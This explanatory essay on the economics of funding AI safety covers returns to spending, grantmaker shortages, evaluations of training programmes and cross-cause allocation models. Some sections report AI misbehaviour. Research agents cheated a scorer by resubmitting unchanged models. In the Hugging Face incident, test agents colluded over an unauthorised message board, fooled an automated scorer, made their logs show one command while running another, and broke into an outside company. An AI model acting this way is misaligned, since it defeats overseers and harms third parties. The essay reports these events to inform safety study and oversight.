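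Returns may fall more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. With square-root returns, a tenfold rise in spending cuts the value of the next dollar only about threefold. AI safety is young enough for this to be relevant, though the number of first-rate researchers is an uncertain guide to progress on the problem.

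### How AI safety has grown

In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours reports that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017 and guesses that the philanthropic total was still under $5 billion in mid-2026. If so, the field lies between the $1 billion and $10 billion used in the worked example. The growth is recent. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Those sums are far larger than older and less complete figures suggest for all donors together.

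Reliable counts of the field's researchers are scarce, but its training programmes have expanded. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what would become MATS, a fellowship for people who want to do AI safety research. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger's account of how MATS grew from a first group of five fellows, with no permanent full-time staff, to several groups a year of around 100 fellows each. By the same account, MATS accepts 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The low acceptance rate suggests that many more people want to enter the field than it has places and mentors for.

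Organisations are also growing. Coefficient recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Another $68 million over three years was recommended for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity.

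Evidence on the quality of the marginal grants comes mostly from the grantmakers themselves. Coefficient's technical AI safety team increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 while tripling its staff, and said that the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. This is compatible with logarithmic returns, which depend on total spending since the field began, because an extra $100 million in one year raises that total only modestly. It would be surprising if returns depended on each year's spending alone.

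The next few years will provide better evidence. If the total is now $5 billion and reaches $10 billion, the basic model predicts that the next dollar's value will fall by about a third. A much larger fall would suggest that money was arriving faster than people could use it well.

### Is money or talent scarce?

Many grantmakers say they already have more money than they can give away responsibly. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient for two and a half years, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, each directs an average of $17 million to $33 million. A forum contributor in *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* earlier put the average at about $10 million and worried that money was growing faster than the number of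 people able to direct it.

Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them. He thinks the field is far from the point where money or ideas would be the main constraint. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

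The blogger Scott Alexander was unconvinced. He named five organisations, including MATS and the AI evaluation group METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well by Coefficient's own standards. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to investigate charities and distribute millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that the Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

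Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want money from other donors so they don't depend on Coefficient, and some are waiting for Coefficient's staff to review them again. Others could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient's standard. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient also can't hire many beginners at once, because it has too few experienced managers to supervise them.

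Muehlhauser answers part of the objection by explaining why money can remain unspent while good organisations want more. But he also concedes that some of those organisations fall below Coefficient's standard, which is what we would expect if returns were falling. Both men could be right about the same charity, since "net positive" is a much lower standard than "better than our other options". Muehlhauser was also writing to recruit staff, which gave him a reason to stress how much each would achieve.

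Coefficient has since made grants easier to approve, which should reduce the queue. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the organisation approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. It still says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

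Money can partly relieve a shortage of people by paying for fellowships, salaries that compete with those at AI companies, and computing power that makes each researcher more productive. But research leaders need years to gain experience. If funding grows rapidly in the meantime, more of it can go to weaker teams, and returns can fall faster than they would if good ideas were the only limit.

Abundant money also attracts people who only pretend to care about the cause. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* recalls that in early 2022, when money from FTX was about to transform effective altruism, one writer reported that people were boasting online of getting grants this way. A commenter notes that marginal projects often offer the largest gains because they are new and neglected, but that their novelty also makes them hard to evaluate and easy to fake. 80,000 Hours also warns grantmakers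 about adverse selection, since other funders may have had good reasons to turn down the proposals that remain.

If a fund already has more money than its staff can assess grants for, another $10,000 may achieve little for a year or more. The donor can achieve more by giving it to an organisation they already have good reason to trust.

### Researchers that cost $4 an hour

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, the shortage of people may matter much less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this in August on ten kinds of bad behaviour for which measures already existed. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth), power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

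For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each cycle went as follows:

- An agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper.
- A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
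- The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
- An evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, using a kind of average that falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. It disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues then tried the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every case, to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Training against only one benchmark didn't generalise, so the agents depended on people having built several good ones.

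Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct contest, and caution that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

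An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours comes to about $130, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents are Anthropic products, so it would be valuable for outsiders to replicate the work.

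A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but an agent more determined to cheat could be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure.

That kind of research may include the most important problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), whose authors include Irving, argues that AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe their next system was safe. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Funding such research could do harm, because false confidence might lead a company to release a system it would otherwise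 have held back.

### What cheap labour does to the value of a dollar

Cheaper research does not necessarily make a donation do much more good, because the research also becomes cheaper for everyone else. The field described earlier has spent $1 billion and will spend another $9 billion before its deadline. If research becomes ten times cheaper from now on, that $9 billion will do the work of $90 billion, and the chance of solving the problem in time will rise from 50% to 98%. But a donor's extra $1 million will raise that chance by only about 0.0024 percentage points, compared with 0.0022 before. The donation pays for ten times as much research, but the total it adds to is about nine times as large. If research became twenty times cheaper, the field would do more than $100 billion worth of work before the deadline. That would solve the problem without the donation, so the extra $1 million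 would add nothing.

The gain would be smaller if labour is only part of the cost. If a project's budget is split equally between researchers' time and computing, even free labour would only double what a dollar buys.

Cheap AI agents probably lower the value of each dollar donated to fix failures that benchmarks can measure, because AI companies have the models, the computing power and a commercial reason to fix these themselves. Donations may become more valuable when they address failures that nobody can yet measure. Agents can only work on a problem once someone has built good tests for it, and people still have to check research that no benchmark can score. If agents make everything else cheap, those tasks will limit progress, and funding them will also make the agents' work more useful.

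Cheap agents can also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could fall behind, because it is easier to get feedback on a system's capabilities than on its safety. If the deadline in the example came when the field had spent only $5 billion, at the old cost of research, the chance of a solution in time would drop from 50% to 35%. The extra $1 million would then raise that chance by 0.0043 percentage points, twice as much as before.

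## What have AI safety grants achieved, and have any done harm?

A model of falling returns compares the next dollar with the last one, but it can't show that the last one achieved anything. Donors to AI safety are trying to prevent a catastrophe, and even complete success would leave little evidence. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10% without safety grants and 9% with them. A safe century is likely either way, so people in 2100 could look back on one and still not know whether the grants had helped.

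Evaluators therefore count intermediate results, such as researchers trained, papers that AI companies use, tests they adopt and laws passed. These are only indirect measures of risk reduction, since a company can adopt a test and then ignore a bad result. Campos and Schiff contrast AI safety with environmental work, where donors can track water quality, wildlife and carbon dioxide.

Judging intermediate results also requires estimating what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff give the example of a grant for research that ten other teams are already pursuing. Such a grant may achieve little, however good the resulting paper is.

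These difficulties help explain why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving added that few small and mid-sized donors would act on cost-effectiveness estimates, which makes them less worth producing. Evaluators can also easily make mistakes about facts that other people know. Michael Dickens built a quick model of AnimalHarmBench, a test meant to improve how AI systems treat animals' interests, and a commenter told him the project had cost about a tenth of what he assumed.

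### Training researchers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers, commissioned models of its own and other groups' training programmes. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which give more weight to more capable researchers and more relevant topics. A programme's benefit is the number of these years expected with it minus the number expected without it. The table shows the models' figures for four programmes aimed at professionals and adds the cost per quality-adjusted research year.

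| Programme | Cost | Extra research years | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition to detect hidden flaws in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | $306 |
| Prize for research on AI that avoids seeking power (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | $102 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |

The models include only the cost of running each event, which is $2,500 per research year for the competition and $35 for the social event. Somebody else has to pay the people these events draw into the field. If each research year also costs $200,000 in salary and overheads, the totals are $202,500 and $200,035, so the 70-fold difference almost disappears. Leaving out salaries is reasonable if the field has plenty of money and too few people, but not if new researchers would compete with existing ones for the same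 grants.

The counterfactual is also a guess. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which applies the same approach to students, describes most of its assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". The modellers then adjusted these guesses to make them consistent. They hadn't discussed the inputs for one programme, the Atlas Fellowship, with its key organisers.

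*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a 2024 survey of alumni from the first four programmes of MATS, a research fellowship. Replies came from 72 people, or 46% of those alumni. Of those who replied, 78% said they were working on AI alignment or control, and one person was working on making AI more capable. The share of all the surveyed alumni in safety work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were.

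MATS has since grown to 446 fellows, who have co-written more than 150 papers, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, but it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

None of these surveys shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and people who can win such a place have other ways into the field. A better test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed out, whom MATS could identify because it already scores and ranks its finalists.

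Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after attending MATS, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient, someone handed him a copy of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about AI risk, in his first week of university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, and joined MATS the next year. Apollo may have needed both the grant and the fellowship. If so, the Fund and MATS could each truthfully say that Apollo wouldn't exist without them, but a donor who added up their claims would count it twice.

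Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% included a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%. MATS, then quite new, got 2%.

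That is reasonable evidence that the programmes reach people who end up in the field. But the survey left out people who attended the same programmes and didn't enter the field, so it can't show how often the programmes work. Some of the people it did cover would have entered the field anyway. One person quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* credits a Coefficient grant and a fellowship with launching their career, but thinks they would probably have found their way into AI governance eventually. If a programme brings a 20-year career forward by two years, it adds only about two years of work.

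### AI safety videos

Abramovitch and Austin (2025) hoped that *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* would be the start of a GiveWell for AI safety. They chose videos because viewing figures are public. They multiplied views by video length and by the share of each video that people watch, assuming 33% where creators didn't supply a figure. They then multiplied by scores for the importance of the audience, how well the message comes across, and their own agreement with it. They included creators' unpaid time in the costs and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income.

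Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24, including a tripling of its score for having an American audience. Paying people the average global wage to watch videos would produce about 10.

The quality scores can easily outweigh the viewing data. Abramovitch and Austin suggest normal ranges of 0.1 to 100 for the audience and 0.01 to 10 for how well the message comes across, so their product can vary a millionfold. The data were uncertain too. Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, received a score of 18 minutes per dollar and said his own figures for viewing time and cost gave 389. Abramovitch stood by his cost estimate, which counts weeks Trazzi had worked before his grant began.

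Abramovitch and Austin acknowledge that they measured average cost-effectiveness, when donors need to know marginal cost-effectiveness. Their method also gives a video full credit for every minute watched, even if its viewers would otherwise have watched another video about AI safety.

The method also doesn't measure what viewers do next, but Abramovitch found some evidence when he asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone mentioned Robert Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch and Austin put the cost of Miles's work over ten years at roughly $1 million. That is about $330,000 per career if he changed only those three, but he probably changed others outside this small group.

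### Reviews of funds

Many donors leave the choice of grants to a fund, so Giving What We Can reviews funds and other evaluators instead of individual charities. In 2023 it recommended Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own catastrophic risks fund. To account for crowding out, it reviewed Longview's grantmaking as a whole, because it expected a gift to the fund to free up money for Longview's other grants.

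It was less sure of its conclusions about the Long-Term Future Fund. The reviewers had conflicts of interest, little expertise in the subject and limited access to information, partly because the Fund had not been set up to be evaluated. They knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker finding than an estimate of risk removed per dollar. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists new reviews of both funds among its next priorities.

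A Manifund staff member said in April 2026 that Manifund had no other evaluations under way, but that a project called grantmaking.ai wanted to recruit people to produce them in large numbers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An investigation from the summer of 2026 is a more concrete example of what safety groups do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research learned over six days at OpenAI. Neither group accepted payment from OpenAI, so work like this depends on donors such as Coefficient.

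In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. They found a way to work out the answer to any task within four hours. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Many therefore worked together to fool the scorer, and some learned to make the record of their actions show one command while they ran another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scorer worked. Attempts to deceive people were rare.

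The investigation changed what at least one expert believed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra lists five things she had got wrong, including the motive, which she had assumed was to steal the answers. OpenAI could address theft by hiding its answers better, but agents that try to defeat whatever judges them will look for weaknesses in the next safeguard too. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to rely on more secure test environments alone.

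OpenAI published its own report and had already revealed some of the main facts in a conference talk, so the public would have learned part of this anyway. The investigators added a more detailed account of the agents' behaviour and motives, from people OpenAI hadn't paid.

Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. To get through about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, they relied heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them, but Cotra told Axios that they can't confirm this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks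 a thorough investigation would need, among other things, the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data.

The investigation is good evidence that independent safety groups can uncover useful information about a dangerous event. It will have reduced risk only if OpenAI trains its models differently, or governments set rules, partly because of the findings.

Cotra thinks that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and hiding information helped. A donor persuaded by Cotra should raise their estimate of the risk, which makes effective safety work more valuable but isn't evidence that any particular grant is effective.

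### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Some critics believe that safety grants have increased the danger from AI. Even a moderate chance of this greatly raises the estimated cost of saving a life. Suppose a set of grants would save lives at $375 each if it worked as intended, as in Lifland's estimate, but has a 30% chance of adding as much risk as it was meant to remove. The expected benefit then falls by 60%, and the cost per life rises to about $940. If the chance of harm is 50%, the expected benefit is zero.

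The usual worry is that safety work speeds up AI development, an effect that people in the field call a capabilities externality. Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the field, closed one of its main programmes because it was unsure whether the programme had done more good than harm.

The best-known case is a grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) recommended $30 million over three years. Under the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, noted in its own announcement that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art.

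Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, not from the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it harder for outsiders to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement of the grant, though they don't show that the decision was wrong.

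Critics say that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI everywhere. According to Campos and Schiff, defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else, while the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. A defender in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* calls it a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. Another commenter answers that the critics don't need to claim this, because without the grant OpenAI might have had less money or accepted worse terms from investors.

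The sum equalled 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced in 2015, and about 0.3% of the $11 billion it had raised by mid-2023. But those backers hadn't paid the full $1 billion by 2017, and early money can matter out of proportion to its share of the total. If early grants did unusual good for AI safety, as some people say, then early grants to an AI developer could also have done unusual harm.

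The benefits are no easier to establish. The defender says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but adds that it is hard to show what difference any board member made. The grant probably had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, and there is little public evidence that the board seat made OpenAI safer. At $5,000 per life, the same $30 million would have saved about 6,000 people from dying of malaria and other diseases.

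### When safety work helps to build AI

Critics make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers rate an AI system's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then use its predictions to train the system. Safety researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, helped develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a program that continues text into ChatGPT. The method probably did more than most safety research to make AI popular.

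Defenders answer that companies wanted their products to follow instructions and would soon have found a similar method. They add that getting AI systems to do what people ask is a large part of the purpose of safety research. This reply is persuasive about the method's long-run importance, but it doesn't show whether safety researchers brought ChatGPT's release forward by a month or by two years.

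Other safety research has much less commercial value. In 2023 Vox reported that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was trying to build a deliberately deceptive AI system to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Discovering that a safeguard fails doesn't immediately improve a product, so donors who worry about speeding up AI have reason to prefer such work.

Safety researchers have also founded AI companies. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led the safety team. Critics say that by founding a rival, they accelerated the race between the two companies. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, told Vox that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by access to the most advanced models, which only well-funded companies can build. Supporters add that Anthropic takes the risks more seriously than some of its competitors. Vox pointed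 out that the argument conveniently justifies raising billions of dollars.

Some graduates of donor-funded programmes have joined this commercial work. A correction to *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists three alumni of the early programmes who reported working on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge and skills. One of these two also worked on alignment. Three people are a small share of the alumni, but a programme's effect on AI progress doesn't depend only on job titles, because a safety researcher whose work makes a model easier to sell may speed up AI more than a junior engineer on the pretraining team.

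Anthropic's founders have pledged far more to charity than donors have ever spent on AI safety, and a supporter could reasonably count that as a benefit of founding the company. But the pledges are worth so much because Anthropic grew so fast, and critics believe this growth increased the danger. A fair estimate has to include both effects.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* accepts that training and outreach can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential allies or empowering people who damage the field. It judges that the work of groups concerned with catastrophic risks has been very positive overall, even counting Sam Bankman-Fried's actions. That judgement comes from someone who knows the grants well but works for their main funder, and she gives no calculation that others could check.

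### Safety work as reputational cover

A company can also use outside safety work to look more responsible than it is. A commenter on the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for allowing an independent inquiry. People who heard only that outsiders had investigated the attack might assume the investigators had also checked OpenAI's safeguards, which the agreement excluded.

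In his summary, Greenblatt lists what the agreement left out and says the investigators could not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. He still considers OpenAI's decision to share the agents' raw reasoning an excellent precedent. The findings also embarrassed the company, so the investigation is hard to dismiss as publicity.

The commenter criticized OpenAI, not the investigators, and proposed that if AI companies don't voluntarily give neutral investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, the law should require it after serious incidents. Without such a law, investigators may learn very little if they refuse a company's terms, but they risk giving the company credibility it hasn't earned if they accept.

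## How does AI safety fare when one model covers every cause?

A donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets or hen welfare has to allow for the chance that a grant does harm, and for the other uncertainties about all three. Rethink Priorities has built the fullest public models for doing this, and it thinks few others are trying. It estimates that only 2% of effective altruism's prioritisation effort in 2025 went into comparing specific options across causes, while the rest went into ranking whole causes or comparing options within one (Rethink Priorities, 2026).

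Its first cross-cause model dates from 2023. A companion study set twelve scenarios for reducing existential risk against health and animal programmes, and ranked them by expected value and under three kinds of risk aversion:

- People who want to avoid the worst give extra weight to preventing the worst states of the world, whatever causes them.
- People with difference-making risk aversion dislike spending money that achieves nothing or does harm.
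- People averse to ambiguity are wary of acting when nobody knows the probabilities.

Suppose $1 million spent on malaria nets would save 200 lives, while the same sum spent on AI safety would have a one in a million chance of preventing human extinction and would otherwise change nothing. AI safety then saves 8,000 lives in expectation, 40 times as many as nets. Someone who wants to avoid the worst will favour AI safety even more strongly, since extinction is about as bad as outcomes get. Someone with strong difference-making risk aversion will choose nets, because the AI grant is almost certain to achieve nothing. Someone averse to ambiguity will probably choose nets too, because the chance might be one in a billion, in which case the AI grant would save only eight lives in expectation.

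AI safety's rank depends on which kind of risk a donor dislikes. Rethink Priorities found that campaigns to free hens from cages were cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable types and levels of risk aversion it considered. These campaigns have fairly good odds of success and reach very large numbers of birds, so they don't rely on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

### Dividing $200 million

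In May 2026, Rethink Priorities opened the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to eight other funds:

- For global health, it covers GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund.
- For animals, it covers the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two programmes of the Navigation Fund, one for farm animals in general and one for cage-free campaigns.
- For catastrophic risks, it covers Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity.

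Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how the model divides the money:

1. Researchers simulate each fund's effects thousands or millions of times. This gives a range of possible results per dollar, in units that suit the fund, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted.
2. They define several worldviews, which are bundles of moral and empirical assumptions. Each worldview has its own moral weights, its own attitude to risk and its own view of how much distant effects should count. It also has a credence, which is the weight it gets in the final decision.
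3. They score every fund under every worldview.
4. They use several methods to combine the worldviews' scores. Each method hands out an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives money. The final split is a weighted average of the methods' answers.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* explains the scoring with examples. (The Donor Compass is the questionnaire that lets donors run the model on their own assumptions.) For each kind of effect, the formula is:

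score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (size of the effect in that period × weight given to that period)

In one example, GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 between 20 and 100 years from now. The weights on those periods are 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7. With a moral weight of 1 for a year of human life, the years saved are worth about 12,900 points. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring the fund's total to 20,024.

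In May, the Cross-Cause Fund recommended giving $92 million of the $200 million (46%) to animal welfare. The EA Animal Welfare Fund's share was 13% of the total, which leaves 33% for the Navigation Fund's two programmes. One reader objected that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare, which implies about 18% for global health and leaves about 36% for catastrophic risks. The Frontier AI Fund shares this 36% with the nuclear and biosecurity funds, so AI safety gets less than animal welfare however the three divide it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the division among those three funds is the least certain part of the allocation because it depends on how much extinction risk comes from AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

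Much less money has moved so far. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was just over $700,000, roughly a third of one step in the model. If the May split still applied, about $320,000 of that went to animals and $250,000 to catastrophic risks.

Diminishing returns are a weak reason to split a sum as small as $700,000. Rethink Priorities answers in its *Frequently asked questions* that each gift is part of a "megadonor", which makes sense if the fund grows or other donors follow its advice.

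### Why the AI fund scores badly

The worked examples use data from March 2026 and the launch version of the method. The simplest one uses a single worldview that counts only humans, gives 10% weight to effects more than 500 years away, and uses expected value. Rethink Priorities then changes only the attitude to risk, making it sceptical of very good outcomes. The table gives the scores of the five funds that help humans.

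| Fund | Score by expected value | Score if sceptical of the upside |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

By expected value, the AI fund scores about 5 × 10²⁵ times as high as GiveWell, but only a tenth as high as the biosecurity and nuclear funds. A donor with this worldview would give the first $10 million to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, the donor would give $60 million to Sentinel Bio, $40 million to the nuclear fund and nothing to the AI fund, because the other two funds' returns never fall to the AI fund's level.

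The sceptical attitude works by discounting the best results in the simulations. Results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, the weight falls quickly:

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (percentile − 97.5))

A result at the 98.25th percentile counts for 10% of its value, and one at the 99th counts for 1%. The weight reaches zero by the 99.9th percentile.

Suppose a grant has 1,000 equally likely results. The best ten are each worth 1,000 points, the worst twenty are each worth −100, and the rest are worth nothing, so the expected value is 8 points. The best ten lie above the 99th percentile, so a sceptic gives them 1% or less of their full weight, and the grant's score falls to about −2. The most likely result is still that nothing happens. Rethink Priorities says the table has negative scores because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, but a small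 chance of serious harm would also produce them.

The two columns together show that harm in some simulations holds the AI fund back. Its score drops by about 2.8 × 10³¹ when the model discounts the best results, while Sentinel Bio's drops by about 1.2 × 10³¹, so the AI fund has more than twice as much to gain in the best simulations. But in the remaining simulations its grants do enough harm, presumably by raising the risk of extinction, to cancel about 96% of that gain. The expected value is the small difference between two very large numbers, so it would be about zero if the benefits in the best cases were 4% smaller. If the harms were a third smaller, the AI fund would score nearly as well as Sentinel Bio.

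Few people could claim to know those numbers to within a factor of two, let alone 4%, so the examples are poor evidence that biosecurity is ten times as cost-effective as AI safety. But they show that in this kind of model, assumptions about how often AI safety work backfires can matter as much as assumptions about how often it succeeds.

### Effects beyond 500 years

The scores of 10³⁰ and above come almost entirely from future generations. Rethink Priorities puts the value of preventing extinction at around 10³² years of human life in the period more than 500 years from now. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, says it largely assumes a time of perils and that modelling other paths for extinction risk would be a real improvement.

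With figures this large, a small weight on the far future has almost the same effect as a large one. If the example's weight on effects beyond 500 years were cut from 10% to 10⁻²⁴ (a trillionth of a trillionth), the AI fund would still score about 550 times as much as GiveWell by expected value. Only a weight of practically zero changes the order. Duffy confirmed, in reply to a commenter on the launch post, that the model can be this sensitive.

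Rethink Priorities limits the problem by using 14 worldviews. Five of these, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Under those five, the catastrophic-risk funds are compared with other funds on the lives they save within a century. Including the five also keeps the other nine from determining the whole budget, provided the method of combining worldviews doesn't let the largest estimates decide the result.

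### Combining views that disagree

Suppose a donor with $10 million gives 20% credence to the worldview based on expected value and 80% to the sceptical one. Rethink Priorities combines them in two ways. The first splits the money by credence and gives each share to the fund that scores highest under that worldview, so GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. The second, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives everything to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio then gets all $10 million, because 20% of its 10³¹ score is still far larger than any score GiveWell can get.

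A donor who trusted both methods equally would take the midpoint, giving $4 million to GiveWell and $6 million to Sentinel Bio.

If a donor averages the scores across worldviews, Sentinel Bio's average stays positive as long as the donor gives the expected-value worldview at least 4.5% credence. The AI fund's average is positive only if that credence is more than 96%, because its score under the sceptical worldview is so negative. Putting AI safety into a model with other causes therefore doesn't guarantee that its huge potential benefits will decide the result, even with a method that gives large numbers more influence.

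Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods, which treat worldviews like delegates negotiating over a budget. Nash bargaining, for example, chooses the split that maximises the product of the delegates' gains over what they would get if talks failed. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by a trillion doesn't change the result, so bigger numbers alone can't win a worldview more of the budget. Rethink Priorities still averages several methods, because philosophers haven't agreed on the right one.

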